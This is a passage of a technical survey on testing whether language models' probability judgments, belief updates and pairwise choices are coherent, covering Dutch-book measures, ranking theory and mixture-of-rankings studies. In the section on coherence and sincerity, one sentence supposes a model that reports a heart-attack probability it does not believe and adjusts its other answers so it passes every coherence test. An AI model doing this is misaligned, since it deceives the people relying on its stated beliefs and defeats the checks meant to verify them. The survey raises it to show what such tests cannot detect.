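We can represent such a person with a set of distributions, attributing to the person only the comparisons that hold in every distribution. A single distribution wouldn't work, because it ranks every pair of events. For the contestant, the set could contain all distributions in which a is at least as probable as b, and b at least as probable as c. As with the earlier ranking of A, B and C, a is more likely than "b or c" in some of these distributions but not in others.

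However, all of them agree that "a or c" is at least as likely as "b or c". The set matches the ranking exactly only if the contestant accepts this comparison too. Konek reports a stronger version of Scott's condition that requires people to accept whatever follows from the comparisons they have already made. A weaker standard requires only that at least one distribution agree with all of a person's comparisons, and the contestant already meets it.

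The weaker standard seems more suitable for testing a language model, because a researcher rarely asks about every event. If no probability distribution fits the answers so far, asking more questions won't make one fit. If some distributions fit, the researcher can use all of them and report a range for each event's probability.

### Testing a model without an answer key

Scott's result is a representation theorem, meaning it proves that a ranking meets certain conditions if and only if numbers of a certain kind reproduce it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems like this to test language models. The tests need only the model's answers, so researchers can apply them to questions that nobody can answer yet. Because the conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, a model that passes can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same answers.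 Savage's conditions concern every conceivable comparison, so Andrews instead uses theorems that apply to a finite set of answers.

For stated probabilities, Andrews uses another theorem of de Finetti's. A set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that some single distribution fits all of them, if and only if nobody could place bets at those probabilities that make a profit whatever happens. Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. If a model gives event Eᵢ the probability pᵢ, a bettor can pay pᵢ for a ticket that is worth 1 if Eᵢ happens and nothing otherwise, or can sell the ticket at the same price. Let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. The model's incoherence is the largest value, over all choices of b with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1, of

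the smallest value, over all outcomes, of b₁(1[E₁] − p₁) + … + bₙ(1[Eₙ] − pₙ)

where 1[Eᵢ] is 1 if Eᵢ happens and 0 if it doesn't. A linear program can find this value, which is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

Suppose that in three separate conversations, a model gives the smoker a 22% chance of a heart attack, an 8% chance of an embolism, and a 36% chance of "heart attack or embolism". The last number should be 30%. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each diagnosis, for 0.10 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combination for 0.12. If the smoker has either condition, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third. Otherwise, nobody pays anything. The bettor makes 0.02 in every case, and no other bets of the same total size guarantee more.

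That figure also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. If we raise both diagnoses by 0.02 and lower the combination by 0.02, the diagnoses become 24% and 10%, which add up to the combination's 34%. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) prove in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the guaranteed profit always equals the size of the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the most that any one probability moves.

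A model can fail the sure-loss test even if its ranking of events fits some distribution, because the test checks the model's numbers and Scott's condition checks only their order. In the example, the model ranks "heart attack or embolism" as most likely, then heart attack, then embolism, which is a reasonable order.

### How coherent language models are

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models, all now obsolete. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

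P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The sums were wrong in the same way as people's. They tended to be too high when they had more plus signs than minus signs, which is what we would expect if something pulls every answer toward 50%. In the explanation that Zhu and Griffiths favour, the average answer for an event with an underlying probability of θ is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where N is the number of samples behind the judgment and β is the strength of the pull. With N = 8 and β = 1, probabilities of 22% for a heart attack, 3% for an embolism and 25% for either become about 28%, 12% and 30%. The two diagnoses now add up to 40% instead of 30%, but the events are in the same order as before. If this explanation is right, the average answers would be incoherent as numbers while ranking events correctly. The results didn't clearly separate it from a rival account in which random noise distorts each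 answer.

Andrews and Sarkar ran the sure-loss test on fifteen more recent models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within various ranges. Each model judged fourteen events per stock, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the total stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. In one unusually bad set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave 0.8167 to the two ranges together.

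Even GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when the prompt included a user comment such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%", and irrelevant details could increase its incoherence tenfold. Randomness wasn't the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five attempts. But when the researchers asked about all fourteen events in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared.

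*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation, but that their answers across separate conversations often break the rules of probability. Within a conversation, the model's earlier numbers are in its context, so it can make later ones match. Coherence across separate conversations is therefore better evidence that the answers come from one stable set of probabilities.

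Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used separate calls for this reason, so that no answer could affect another. The study tests the law of total probability on seven frontier models. The law says that a direct estimate of X should equal an average over the possible states z of some hidden fact:

P(X) = P(z₁) P(X | z₁) + P(z₂) P(X | z₂) + …

where P(X | z) is the probability of X if z is true. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. A source may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from its record. The correct probability that one of them, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The average is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which is also the correct direct answer. Potash compared each model's direct answer with the average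 it implied through its other answers, and measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Correlation of gap with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
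| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

The least coherent model had a gap about 4.5 times as large as the most coherent one. The average gap was less than two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Models that reasoned for longer didn't seem to have smaller gaps, and a model's gap didn't seem to shrink when it reasoned for longer about a reworded version of the same question.

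The models' probabilities for the possible states of the hidden fact usually added up to almost exactly 1, and gaps were tiny in synthetic items that stated all the numbers. The largest gaps came from claims made up of several linked statements, where the model had to interpret phrases such as "almost always correct". Checking only whether probabilities add up to 1 would have missed most of the incoherence.

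Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to see whether the gaps were stable. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but most of GLM's gap changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap remained under every wording. These estimates come from only 83 cases, so they are fairly uncertain.

Incoherence predicted mistakes in every model. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a gap of at most 0.1. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong, though the gap doesn't show which. The average was closer to the truth for 64% of Gemini's incoherent answers, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer was usually better.

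### Changing beliefs in response to evidence

Coherence also applies to how probabilities change. Suppose a model gives the smoker a 22% chance of a heart attack, and believes that a blood test comes back positive for 90% of patients who are having one and 10% of those who aren't. By Bayes' theorem, a positive test should raise the probability to

0.22 × 0.9 / (0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.1) ≈ 72%

If the model gives 50%, its new probability conflicts with its own earlier ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tests models trained only to predict text and finds that larger and more capable ones come closer to following the theorem. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that models that don't reason before they answer fail to update accurately.

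*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for a model to take account of evidence. It measures the "information processing gap" of each, which is how far the result departs from Bayes' theorem. Some methods were nearly Bayesian and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, but the rules of thumb often led to better performance on the tasks that used the probabilities. The researchers conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. If a model is mistaken about how often the blood test is positive, an exact calculation will carry that mistake into the answer, while a rule of thumb might partly correct it.

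### Coherence, accuracy and sincerity

In one sense, coherence always improves accuracy. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes a theorem about scoring rules that reward honest forecasts. For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that gets a better score whatever happens. In the earlier example, the model gave 22%, 8% and 36%, and the nearest coherent numbers were 24%, 10% and 34%. If the score is the sum of squared errors, the coherent numbers beat the originals by 0.0012 whether the smoker has a heart attack, an embolism or neither.

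But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a coherent forecast is a good one. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Among their fifteen models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This pattern was observed only in those models on that task, and it could fail for a model with consistent but mistaken beliefs.

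Coherence doesn't show sincerity either. A model that thinks the smoker probably has reflux could report a 70% chance of a heart attack, adjust all its other answers to match, and pass every test in this section. Conversely, Yamin and colleagues note that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. For example, a doctor who overestimates every rare disease might give probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

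A coherent ranking might not be about likelihood. As *Scaled Boolean Algebras* notes, Scott's method also applies to quantities other than probability. A ranking of events will meet his condition if each outcome has a score of zero or more, at least one score is above zero, and events are ranked by the sum of their outcomes' scores. Suppose a model ranks events by expected harm, and treats a heart attack or an embolism as 100 times as harmful as reflux or a muscle strain. The original probabilities for reflux, heart attack, muscle strain and embolism were 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so their scores are 0.61, 22, 0.14 and 3. Dividing by the total gives about 2%, 85%, 1% and 12%. These numbers obey the rules of probability, but a doctor who took them as the model's beliefs would think it gave a heart attack an 85% chance, when it actually gives a heart attack 22% and reflux 61%.

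## Can ranks of disbelief stand in for probabilities?

In 1983, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced an alternative to probabilities that he now calls ranking theory. It gives each possible world a number for how firmly a person disbelieves it, and derives the person's other beliefs from those numbers. In *A Survey of Ranking Theory* (2009), he explains that ranks should represent both what someone believes and how those beliefs change with evidence. Researchers in logic-based AI still use the theory. *Semantic Bridges Between First Order c-Representations and Cost-Based Semantics* (2025), for example, uses it to model reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

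### The rules

A rank is a whole number from 0 upward, or infinity for something impossible. Rank 0 means that the person doesn't disbelieve the world at all, and a higher rank means firmer disbelief. If κ(A) is the rank of event A, the main rules are:

- At least one world has rank 0.
- κ(A or B) is the lower of κ(A) and κ(B).
- κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

Under the minimum rule for "or", an event has the same rank as the least disbelieved world in it. Some world has rank 0, and whichever of an event and its opposite contains that world must also have rank 0. So nobody can disbelieve both, which Spohn calls the law of negation.

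A person believes A if they disbelieve its opposite, so that κ(not A) is above 0. If A and its opposite both have rank 0, the person suspends judgment. Suppose a doctor considers only three diagnoses for the smoker, and gives reflux rank 0, heart attack rank 1 and muscle strain rank 4:

| Event | Rank | Rank of its opposite | The doctor's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 0 | 1 | Believes it |
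| Heart attack | 1 | 0 | Disbelieves it |
| Muscle strain | 4 | 0 | Disbelieves it |
| Heart attack or muscle strain | 1 | 0 | Disbelieves it |
| Reflux or heart attack | 0 | 4 | Believes it |

If the doctor instead gave rank 0 to heart attack, both reflux and "not reflux" would have rank 0. The doctor would then suspend judgment about reflux but still believe "reflux or heart attack".

The rule for "given" determines what the doctor would believe after ruling out reflux. In the table, "not reflux" has rank 1, so heart attack falls to 1 − 1 = 0 and muscle strain to 4 − 1 = 3. The doctor would then believe that the smoker is having a heart attack.

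Beliefs derived from ranks are always consistent and always include whatever follows logically from them. The doctor in the table believes "not a heart attack" and "not a muscle strain", and so also believes "neither". A rule that equates belief with a probability above 90% doesn't guarantee this. If a heart attack and a muscle strain each have a 7% chance, each denial has a probability of 93%, but "neither" has only 86%.

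Spohn also allows a stricter standard, under which a person believes A only if κ(not A) is above some chosen number. If that number is 2, the doctor still believes that the smoker doesn't have a muscle strain, but suspends judgment about reflux and heart attack. Beliefs remain consistent and logically complete whatever number we choose.

### Why the ranks are more than an order

A second doctor might give reflux a rank of 0, heart attack 1 and muscle strain 2, which is the same order as the first doctor's. Both then get a normal result from a troponin test. Neither would find that result surprising if the patient had reflux or a muscle strain, but both would disbelieve it to degree 2 if the patient had a heart attack.

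The rank of "heart attack and a normal result" is therefore 1 + 2 = 3, while the ranks for the other two diagnoses stay the same. A normal result has rank 0 overall because it is unsurprising with reflux, so there is nothing to subtract. The first doctor's ranks become 0, 3 and 4, and the second doctor's become 0, 3 and 2. Only the second doctor now finds a muscle strain more plausible than a heart attack, so if both later rule out reflux, the first will believe it is a heart attack and the second a muscle strain.

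The size of the gaps between ranks therefore affects what a person will believe later. The unit is arbitrary, since doubling every rank, including those for the test results, would leave all the doctors' beliefs the same. We can interpret a rank as the number of independent, barely reliable sources that would have to assert something before the person stopped disbelieving it.

### Belief revision with only an order

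Other theories of belief change don't use numbers. The best known is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that when new evidence contradicts a person's beliefs, logic alone can't determine which beliefs to give up. A plausibility ordering of worlds can determine this. The person believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that fit the evidence.

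An ordering of worlds by plausibility determines what a person should believe after one piece of evidence, but the person needs a new ordering before the next piece arrives. Several rules can produce one. Natural revision, as *Iterated belief revision* (2025) describes it, moves the most plausible worlds that fit the evidence to the top and keeps the rest in order. Lexicographic revision moves every world that fits the evidence above every world that doesn't and keeps the order within each group, according to *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025). Restrained revision is a compromise in which new evidence also affects the less plausible worlds but counts for less there than earlier evidence.

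Suppose a doctor ranks reflux first, heart attack second and muscle strain third, then gets evidence against a heart attack. Natural revision leaves this order unchanged, because reflux fits the evidence and is already at the top. Lexicographic revision moves muscle strain above heart attack. The doctors with ranks reached the same two orders, but their ranks determined which order each of them reached, whereas here it depends on the choice of rule.

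The loss is greater when similar evidence arrives repeatedly. If the doctor with ranks 0, 1 and 4 gets two independent normal results, the ranks become 0, 3 and 4 after the first test and 0, 5 and 4 after the second. Heart attack becomes less plausible than muscle strain only after both tests. No rule that uses just the order and the evidence can produce this result. The order is the same before each test, so the rule must either reverse the two diagnoses after the first test or not reverse them at all.

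A doctor could avoid this problem by sorting every combination of diagnosis and test results by plausibility in advance, but three diagnoses and twenty tests with two possible results each give more than three million combinations. With ranks, the doctor needs only the rank of each diagnosis and the rank of each result given each diagnosis, as long as the tests are independent once the diagnosis is known.

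### Ranks as orders of magnitude

Ranks behave much like orders of magnitude of probability. If each world has a probability proportional to ε raised to the power of its rank, where ε is a small number such as 0.01, then ranks of 0, 1 and 4 give reflux about 99%, heart attack about 1% and muscle strain about one in a hundred million. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding ranks, and dividing them to subtracting ranks, which is why conditional ranks involve a subtraction. Adding probabilities corresponds roughly to taking the lowest rank, because the largest probability makes up nearly all of the total.

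No probabilities can order all the events exactly as these ranks do. Heart attack has a lower rank than muscle strain, but "reflux or heart attack" and "reflux or muscle strain" both have rank 0. This tie violates additivity, because if heart attack is more probable than muscle strain, "reflux or heart attack" must be more probable than "reflux or muscle strain". That is true even of big-stepped probabilities, under which each outcome is more probable than all the less probable ones together.

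The psychologists Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, give a formula for converting probabilities into ranks:

κ(A) = log_b P(A) − log_b P(most probable world)

where b is a number between 0 and 1 that plays the same role as ε. If b is 1/e, or about 0.37, and the probabilities come from a softmax at temperature 1, the rank of each outcome is the gap between its logit and the highest logit. The smoker's original four diagnoses had logits of 3, 2, 1.5 and 0, so their ranks would be 0, 1, 1.5 and 3. (Spohn's general definition allows fractions.)

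For single outcomes, this conversion loses no information, and updating the ranks gives the same result as Bayes' theorem. The conversion fails for events that combine outcomes. For example, the minimum rule gives "heart attack or muscle strain" a rank of 1, but the formula gives about 0.5 because their combined probability is higher than that of either diagnosis alone.

This error can become serious when there are many alternatives. Suppose a language model gives its best answer a logit that is 3 higher than the logits of 50 other answers. If we treat the gaps as ranks, the best answer has rank 0 and "some other answer" has rank 3, so the model counts as firmly believing its best answer. But each of the other answers is about a twentieth as probable as the best one, so together the 50 are about 2.5 times as probable as the best one, which has a probability of only 29%.

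Ranks also can't replace probabilities in calculations of expected loss, because the best choice can depend on ε, and the ranks don't determine its value. In the earlier example, missing a heart attack had a loss of 100 and falsely reporting one had a loss of 1. With ranks of 0, 1 and 4, an ε of 0.1 gives a heart attack a probability of about 9%, so reporting a heart attack is better. If ε is 0.001, the probability of a heart attack is only about 0.1%, and reporting reflux is better.

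### The lottery test

A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one must win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. Someone who believes this of every ticket, and also believes whatever follows from their beliefs, must believe all the tickets will lose, even though they know one will win.

According to *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Igor Douven, some philosophers respond to the lottery paradox by rejecting or modifying the principle that we should believe whatever is highly probable. Others weaken the principle that we should believe the conjunction of the things we believe. Spohn insists on consistency and logical completeness, so ranking theory has to give up the link between belief and high probability.

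Go and Anderson suggest in their introduction that the theory can give every lottery ticket a high rank of disbelief while maintaining "the conditional belief that one ticket must win". The minimum rule doesn't allow this. If every ticket has rank 5, "some ticket wins" also has rank 5, so the person disbelieves that any ticket will win. The ranks also break the rule that at least one world has rank 0, because one ticket must win and so no other world could have that rank.

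Making the belief conditional doesn't help. Given that some ticket wins, each ticket's rank is 5 − 5 = 0, so the person no longer disbelieves that any given ticket will win. The only conditional belief left is that some ticket wins if some ticket wins, which is true of any lottery.

A person who treats all the tickets alike must therefore give each one rank 0 and suspend judgment about whether it will win. This is consistent, but it loses much information about uncertainty. Someone who considers heads and tails equally likely would also give both rank 0. The coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and the lottery has almost 10, but each coin face gets the same rank as each ticket.

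### Experiments on people

Go and Anderson also tested whether people's judgments follow the rules. In six experiments, University of Waterloo students rated how surprised they would be by various events, from 0 for "not surprising" to infinity for "impossible". Because the subjects were human, the results aren't evidence about language models.

The students didn't generally follow the minimum rule. In the first experiment, 168 of them imagined meeting a lifelong resident of Quebec who speaks only one language. The median rating was 5 for Spanish, 10 for Urdu and 8 for "Spanish or Urdu". Go and Anderson conclude that people tended to average the two ratings instead of taking the lower one. Questions about Boston temperatures were an exception. The median was 6 for a high of −9 to 0°C, 2 for 1 to 10°C, and 2 for either. The two ranges are next to each other, so students may have treated them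 as one wide range.

Averaging doesn't follow the rules of probability either, because "Spanish or Urdu" can't be less likely than Spanish alone. The experiments therefore count against the minimum rule as a description of how people reason, but they don't favour probability over ranks.

The law of negation did better. In the third experiment, 200 students rated both events and their opposites, and most avoided disbelieving both. The exception was a lottery in which they held 900 of the 1,000 tickets, where many students gave ratings above 0 to both winning and losing. Go and Anderson attribute this to scepticism about gambling. Another possible explanation is that surprise isn't quite the same as disbelief, since someone could expect to win and still be a little surprised when it happens.

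The ratings didn't correspond closely to probabilities either. In the first experiment, students gave a rating of 0 to events whose probabilities they estimated at anywhere from 0 to 1. The relationship was closer in the fourth experiment, where students played hide-and-seek against computer opponents and could learn how often each opponent used each of three rooms.

Go and Anderson argue that ranks reflected the true frequencies in this game better than stated probabilities did. When an opponent used all three rooms equally often, more than half of the students gave matching ranks, while about a third gave matching probabilities. But this comparison seems to favour ranks, because a student only has to rank the rooms equally, whereas each probability has to be close to one third. Across all the opponents, stated probabilities correlated more strongly with the true probabilities (0.87) than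 ranks did (0.77).

The last two experiments used a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If these bets reflect what people think is likely, they violate additivity, because adding yellow to both sides shouldn't reverse the comparison. Among 290 students, 49% showed this pattern in their first bets, but only 9% showed it in their ranks.

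Go and Anderson take this as a sign that the pattern comes more from betting than from belief. Unlike the bets, the ranks also allowed ties, and in the fifth experiment 41% of students gave equal ranks in both comparisons. When Go and Anderson combined four rounds of bets, so that students could show indifference by splitting their choices, the pattern fell to about 1%. Some students may have considered the colours equally likely and used the known odds to break the tie, which would make their bets look inconsistent even though their beliefs were consistent.

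## Do a language model's choices form a single ranking?

Go and Anderson's students often looked inconsistent in single bets, but almost never when several rounds of bets were combined. Researchers similarly tend to combine many of a language model's choices before they look for a ranking, so they may find an order that the separate choices lack.

### From choices to scores

Repeated forced choices between the smoker's diagnoses give each one a win rate, which is enough for a simple ranking. Many researchers also fit a score to each outcome. In the Bradley–Terry model, outcome i has a score sᵢ, and the probability that a model picks it over outcome j is

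P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

This is a softmax over two outcomes. If the scores were the smoker's original logits of 3, 2, 1.5 and 0, the model would pick reflux over heart attack 73% of the time, heart attack over muscle strain 62%, and reflux over muscle strain 82%.

The researcher looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Who can we trust?* that with these scores, each outcome's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. So if every pair comes up equally often, ranking outcomes by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate.

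The scores are not credences. They would be the logarithms of the model's credences, up to an additive constant, if the model picked each diagnosis with probability proportional to its credence in it. But if the model always picked the likelier diagnosis, the same diagnosis would win every comparison between a given pair, and the gaps between the best-fitting scores would grow without limit, even if the credences were nearly equal.

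The best-known study of this kind is about preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They used a Thurstone model, in which each outcome's score varies randomly around an average, following a bell curve:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

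μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an outcome's score, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This model and the Bradley–Terry model are both random utility models, in which each option gets a randomly varying score and the option with the highest score is chosen.

A Bradley–Terry fit returns a ranking even if the choices don't form one. Suppose a model picks reflux over heart attack 70% of the time, heart attack over muscle strain 70% of the time, and muscle strain over reflux 60% of the time. These majorities form a cycle. The average win rates are 55% for reflux, 50% for heart attack and 45% for muscle strain, so the fit puts reflux first and muscle strain last. It predicts that reflux beats muscle strain 57% of the time, but reflux wins only 40% of the time.

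Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate of cycles fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% we would expect from random choices. They also checked whether the fitted scores predicted choices left out of the fit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses the same method and requires at least 85% accuracy on such choices, and all 28 of its fits met that threshold. These are good signs, but a fit can predict 85% of choices while the other 15% follow a pattern that no single ranking would produce.

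### Weak and strong transitivity

A model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, so stricter tests use the probabilities of its choices. Let p(A, B) be the probability that a model picks A over B, and suppose p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 50%.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires p(A, C) to be at least 50%.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires p(A, C) to be at least as high as the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C).

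If p(A, B) is 70% and p(B, C) is 60%, a p(A, C) of 75% passes both tests. A value of 55% passes only the weak test, and 45% fails both.

Bradley–Terry choices always pass the strong test, because the gap in score between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. The same is true of any random utility model whose random variation is independent and has the same distribution for every outcome, but not of random utility models in general.

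For example, suppose the average scores in a Thurstone model are 2 for reflux, 1 for heart attack and 0 for muscle strain, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Reflux then beats heart attack 92% of the time, heart attack beats muscle strain 63%, and reflux beats muscle strain only 74%. These choices fail the strong test, although the average scores form a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes, so their model allows such choices.

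A model could also switch between several rankings. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

- reflux, heart attack, muscle strain
- heart attack, muscle strain, reflux
- muscle strain, reflux, heart attack

Reflux is above heart attack in two of the three rankings, heart attack is above muscle strain in two, and muscle strain is above reflux in two. The model therefore picks the first condition in each pair with a probability of 2/3. The choices fail even the weak test, although each ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in the eighteenth century.

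Mixtures of rankings have to obey a different rule:

p(A, B) + p(B, C) − p(A, C) ≤ 1

Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, with A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, so A must be above C at least that often. A mixture can still produce a cycle, in which majorities put A above B, B above C, and C above A. If the three majorities are the same size, they can't be larger than 2/3.

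Neither weak transitivity nor the mixture rule implies the other. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each holding without the other. If p(A, B), p(B, C) and p(A, C) are 100%, 100% and 50%, they are weakly transitive but don't fit a mixture. If they are 60%, 60% and 40%, they fit a mixture but aren't weakly transitive.

### Seven open models and four tasks

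In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested whether a single ranking can explain the choices of seven open-weight models. They used four tasks with 50 items each. The two factual tasks asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life (the time half of a sample takes to decay). The other two asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task, in four wordings and both orders.

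To measure departures from strong transitivity, Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by win rate and, for every set of three, calculated how far the probability for the outer pair fell short of the larger of the other two probabilities. Some shortfall occurs by chance, so they simulated 1,000 sets of choices in which each probability depended only on the gap between the two items' win rates. The models' shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order of presentation at a time.

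On the factual tasks, the excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 7.7 points for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives. The smallest values are weak evidence against a single ranking, because the simulation relies on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent, identical noise can explain the choices. Their claim that this rules out every random utility model is too strong, because some random utility models can fail their test, such as a Thurstone model with unequal variances or a mixture of rankings.

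They propose a mixture as the explanation. In their model, each choice begins with a random draw of one of up to five rankings, where ranking k has probability πₖ. With probability αₖ the model then tosses a coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's scores:

p(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × exp(sᵢₖ) / (exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))]

The coin toss is there because models sometimes refuse to choose, or say that they are picking at random. To count the rankings, Chawla and colleagues use the exponential of the entropy of the weights πₖ, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. The results for the factual tasks were:

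| Model | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 2.97 |

The fit for Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives didn't converge well. Counts near five are also less reliable, because the method recovers five known rankings less accurately than it recovers four or fewer.

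The extra rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Having only one ranking isn't a sign of knowledge, though. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge of half-lives may end up with a single uninformative ranking.

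On the subjective tasks, the counts of rankings ranged from 1.00 to 3.49 for jokes and from 1.00 to 4.89 for the runaway car. People's answers about the car also came from several rankings. The one with the most weight (59%) favored children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favored doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the 59% one.

The mixture can't fully explain the results, because some models with a count of 1.00 still failed the test for a single ranking. OLMo had one of the largest excesses on half-lives, and the two Gemma models had excesses of 3.1 and 4.1 points. Unequal variances might explain such cases. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items.

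A model with consistent beliefs can still make inconsistent factual choices. Suppose a model considers three orders of city size equally likely, and they follow the same pattern as the three rankings of diagnoses above. It then gives a 2/3 probability to A being larger than B, to B being larger than C, and to C being larger than A. These credences are coherent, but if the model always picks the city it considers more likely to be larger, its choices form a cycle.

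This can't happen with the smoker's diagnoses if the question is which is more likely, because each diagnosis then has a single probability. A cycle in those answers would show that the model wasn't consistently comparing probabilities from one distribution. Results on cities and isotopes are therefore only indirect evidence about how well a model ranks outcomes by likelihood.

### Moral choices and the order of presentation

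Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was morally worse. The violations covered seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers, and in another, a boy throws rocks at cows. There were six groups of descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders, which gave twelve sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in all.

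The researchers read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" directly, so they didn't need to repeat any questions. They then applied three tests to each set. The first was weak transitivity. The second required a single ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability on every pair. The third checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles could produce the probabilities exactly.

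| Model | Weak transitivity | 90% certainty | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All sets, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak test, which a set fails if even one of its 35 triples is intransitive. The 24 failed sets contained 39 intransitive triples in total, under 2% of the 2,100 triples in the study. If a model chose between the principles by tossing coins, only about 0.24% of sets would be transitive.

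In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) found a similarly low rate of cycles in JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and doesn't write text. JEV compared every pair among 80 answers to an open-ended survey question, and 639 of the 82,160 triples, or 0.8%, formed a cycle. Weak transitivity held in 98% of the cases they checked, but strong transitivity held in only 80%. JEV was therefore nearly consistent in which of two answers it favored, but the sizes of its probabilities often didn't fit a single scale.

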